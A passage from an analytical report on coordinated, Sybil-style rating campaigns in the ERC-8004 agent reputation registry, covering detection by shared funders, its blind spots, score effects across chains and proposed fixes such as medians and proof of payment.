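The ratings from the largest groups support the charge of coordination. On BNB Smart Chain, one address funded 20 reviewers that wrote 21,863 ratings, about three quarters of the chain's total, and 73 per cent of those ratings were 70. On Ethereum, nine reviewers with a common funder wrote 90 ratings of only three agents, and 89 per cent of those ratings were 100.

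For smaller groups, a shared funder is weaker evidence. Customers who withdraw currency from the same exchange may all be funded from one address, and a platform may pay its users' first fees. Xiong and colleagues exclude smart contracts as funders but do not describe excluding exchanges, and they give no error rate. In their abstract, they say that the flagged reviewers show coordinated Sybil behaviour, whereas Zhang and colleagues more cautiously describe the same reviewers as participants in "candidate" campaigns.

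Ratings that cite payments give another reason for caution about the method's flags. On Base, the method flagged 713 of the 770 ratings that cited a payment. Xiong and colleagues matched the payments cited in 669 of the 770 to real transactions, so at least 612 of the flagged ratings cited a real payment. The reviewers may have copied other people's payment details or paid accounts of their own, but some may be genuine customers with a common funder.

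The method can also miss campaigns. A careful operator can fund each wallet from a different source, and because the method excludes smart contracts, it misses one of the clearest cases. On Base, one operator used a contract to fund 80 wallets, each of which gave ten agents a score of 100. Only one of the wallets made any transactions after that.

The effect of flagged ratings on scores varied by chain. Among agents that also had other ratings, flagged ratings raised the median score by 11 points on Ethereum, lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain, and hardly changed it on Base. The increase on Ethereum was largest, at about 16 points, for agents with a valid file and a declared service, the agents Ada would be most likely to consider.

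We would have good reason to doubt the ratings even if every flagged reviewer were honest. On Base, 41 per cent of rated agents had no link to a registration file, so a client couldn't have learned from the registry what they offered or how to reach them. For 159 agents that declared registrations on both BNB Smart Chain and Base and had ratings on each, the correlation between the two scores was only 0.05. Nearly all of these agents scored above 90 on BNB Smart Chain, which leaves little variation to compare, but a client who saw those scores would still have learned almost nothing about how the same agents scored on Base.

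All of these ratings had valid signatures, and anyone could see which address had sent them. Authentication worked as designed, but Ada could still learn little from the average ratings about how an agent would treat her.

Better filtering would have left few usable ratings. Singh advises using only ratings that come from known clients or carry proof of payment. Of about 155,000 ratings on the three chains, 772 cited a payment, and only 57 of those came from reviewers the study had not flagged.

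### What the study recommends

Xiong and colleagues shared their findings with the Ethereum team and proposed six changes.

- Define one test for whether an agent is active, and hide those that fail it.
- Give each tag a fixed unit and range, and create one standard tag for overall ratings.
- Replace the plain average with a median or a similar measure, and limit how much each reviewer can contribute.
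- Require proof of a real dealing, or at least show how many ratings have it.
- Make influence more expensive as the stakes rise, for example through deposits or by giving more weight to reviewers who have paid more.
- Provide a standard filter that groups reviewers by funder or by verified identity and caps each group's influence.

Fixed units would be the easiest to adopt, and some projects already use them. They would make ratings comparable but not honest.

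Even with a median, a few addresses could outvote the honest clients, because the average rated agent had only two to seven ratings. Proof of payment would stop people from rating agents they have never paid, but Bo could pay itself from a second wallet and lose only the fee. Giving more weight to ratings backed by larger payments would favor whoever moves the most money between their own accounts. Deposits would require someone to decide which ratings are false.

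Grouping addresses by funder would make an attack harder, but attackers would fund their wallets from separate sources. Honest reviewers who funded their wallets from the same exchange might also be grouped together and have to share one reviewer's influence. The systems by Zhang and colleagues and by Ramji and colleagues don't have to work out which addresses belong together, because they measure trust from each buyer's own dealings.

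### Newer counts

The standard was still a draft in September 2026. The registries have kept growing but still contain few ratings. In *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, OB-David counted 34,019 agents on Ethereum by 9 June 2026, of which 95 per cent had no ratings from clients. Agents seldom rated one another. More active agents tended to have better reputations, but OB-David thinks this is probably because they had more opportunities to receive feedback.

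ASPERN's count from about the end of November covers more blockchains, so it isn't directly comparable with the figures for May. It lists 2.36 million registrations and 911,582 ratings. Ten addresses wrote 34 per cent of the ratings, down from 42 per cent in an earlier, undated count on ASPERN's *Overview*. But the share of rated agents with exactly one rater rose from 81 to 92 per cent. For those agents, a median is just one rater's opinion, and Ada would have to know the rater to interpret it.

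The registrations belong to 2.06 million different addresses, or about 1.1 agents per address. Most agents therefore have their own address, but addresses are free to create, so one operator could hold many of them. A similar ratio on Moltbook might have suggested that nearly every agent had its own operator.

### Commercial ratings and norms

ERC-8004 collects feedback about services, so these results don't show whether gossip can sustain a norm. Testing that would require a rule that agents expect one another to follow and evidence of how they treat those who break it, and the registry's records contain neither. Xiong and colleagues also didn't examine whether agents with bad ratings lost business or whether manipulated ratings cost anyone money.

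Agents could use the registry for norms, because clients can invent their own tags. For example, they could tag every seller that deals with Bo. But one party could tag the same seller from thirty addresses, which would cost about $1.65 on Ethereum or 8 cents on Base at the median fees of early 2026.
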